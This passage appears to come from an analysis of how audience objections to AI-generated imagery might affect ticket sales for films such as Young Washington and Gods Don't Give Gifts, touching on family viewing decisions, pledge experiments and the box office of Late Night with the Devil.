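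People's answers to a general question about AI also may not predict which films they see, because they choose a film for its story, its stars or the date. Somebody who opposes AI in films might still take the family to see George Washington on the Fourth of July. Many viewers won't know how a film was made, and they can't boycott AI they haven't noticed. Janice Min, who runs the media company that publishes The Ankler, told Business Insider that "everyone's lying just a little bit" about AI in Hollywood and that studios understate how much they use. She was generalising in that remark, which PetaPixel quotes. Avary would find it harder to conceal his use of AI because he has already told millions of podcast listeners about it.

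Stated dislike of AI films may matter more for a family film in one respect, because families decide together. If 30% of adults refused to see AI films and partners formed their opinions independently, both parents would be willing to see one in only 49% of two-parent families. Couples tend to agree, so the real figure would be between 49% and 70%.

Wang and Liang asked people about pledging money in their Kickstarter experiments, which came closer to measuring what people would buy. The results suggest that the objection would affect purchases. A similar test for films could tell only half the participants that AI had generated one of two films, then let everyone choose a ticket to one of them.

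Box office figures show what people paid to see, but not how many stayed away. *Late Night with the Devil*, a horror film with some AI-generated artwork, faced calls for a boycott in 2024 and still took $2.8 million within days of opening (Waite, 2024, *Late Night With The Devil takes $666,666 at box office, despite boycotts*). It might have taken more without the artwork, or less without the publicity from the argument. The same uncertainty applies to *Young Washington*.

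Both films also had human actors on screen, and audiences may forgive a generated river or a few pictures more easily than a generated cast. *Gods Don't Give Gifts* should provide the first figures for a fully generated film in wide American release. It is due in theatres nine weeks before Easter, so any chain Avary asks to show his faith-based film will probably know how London's film did.
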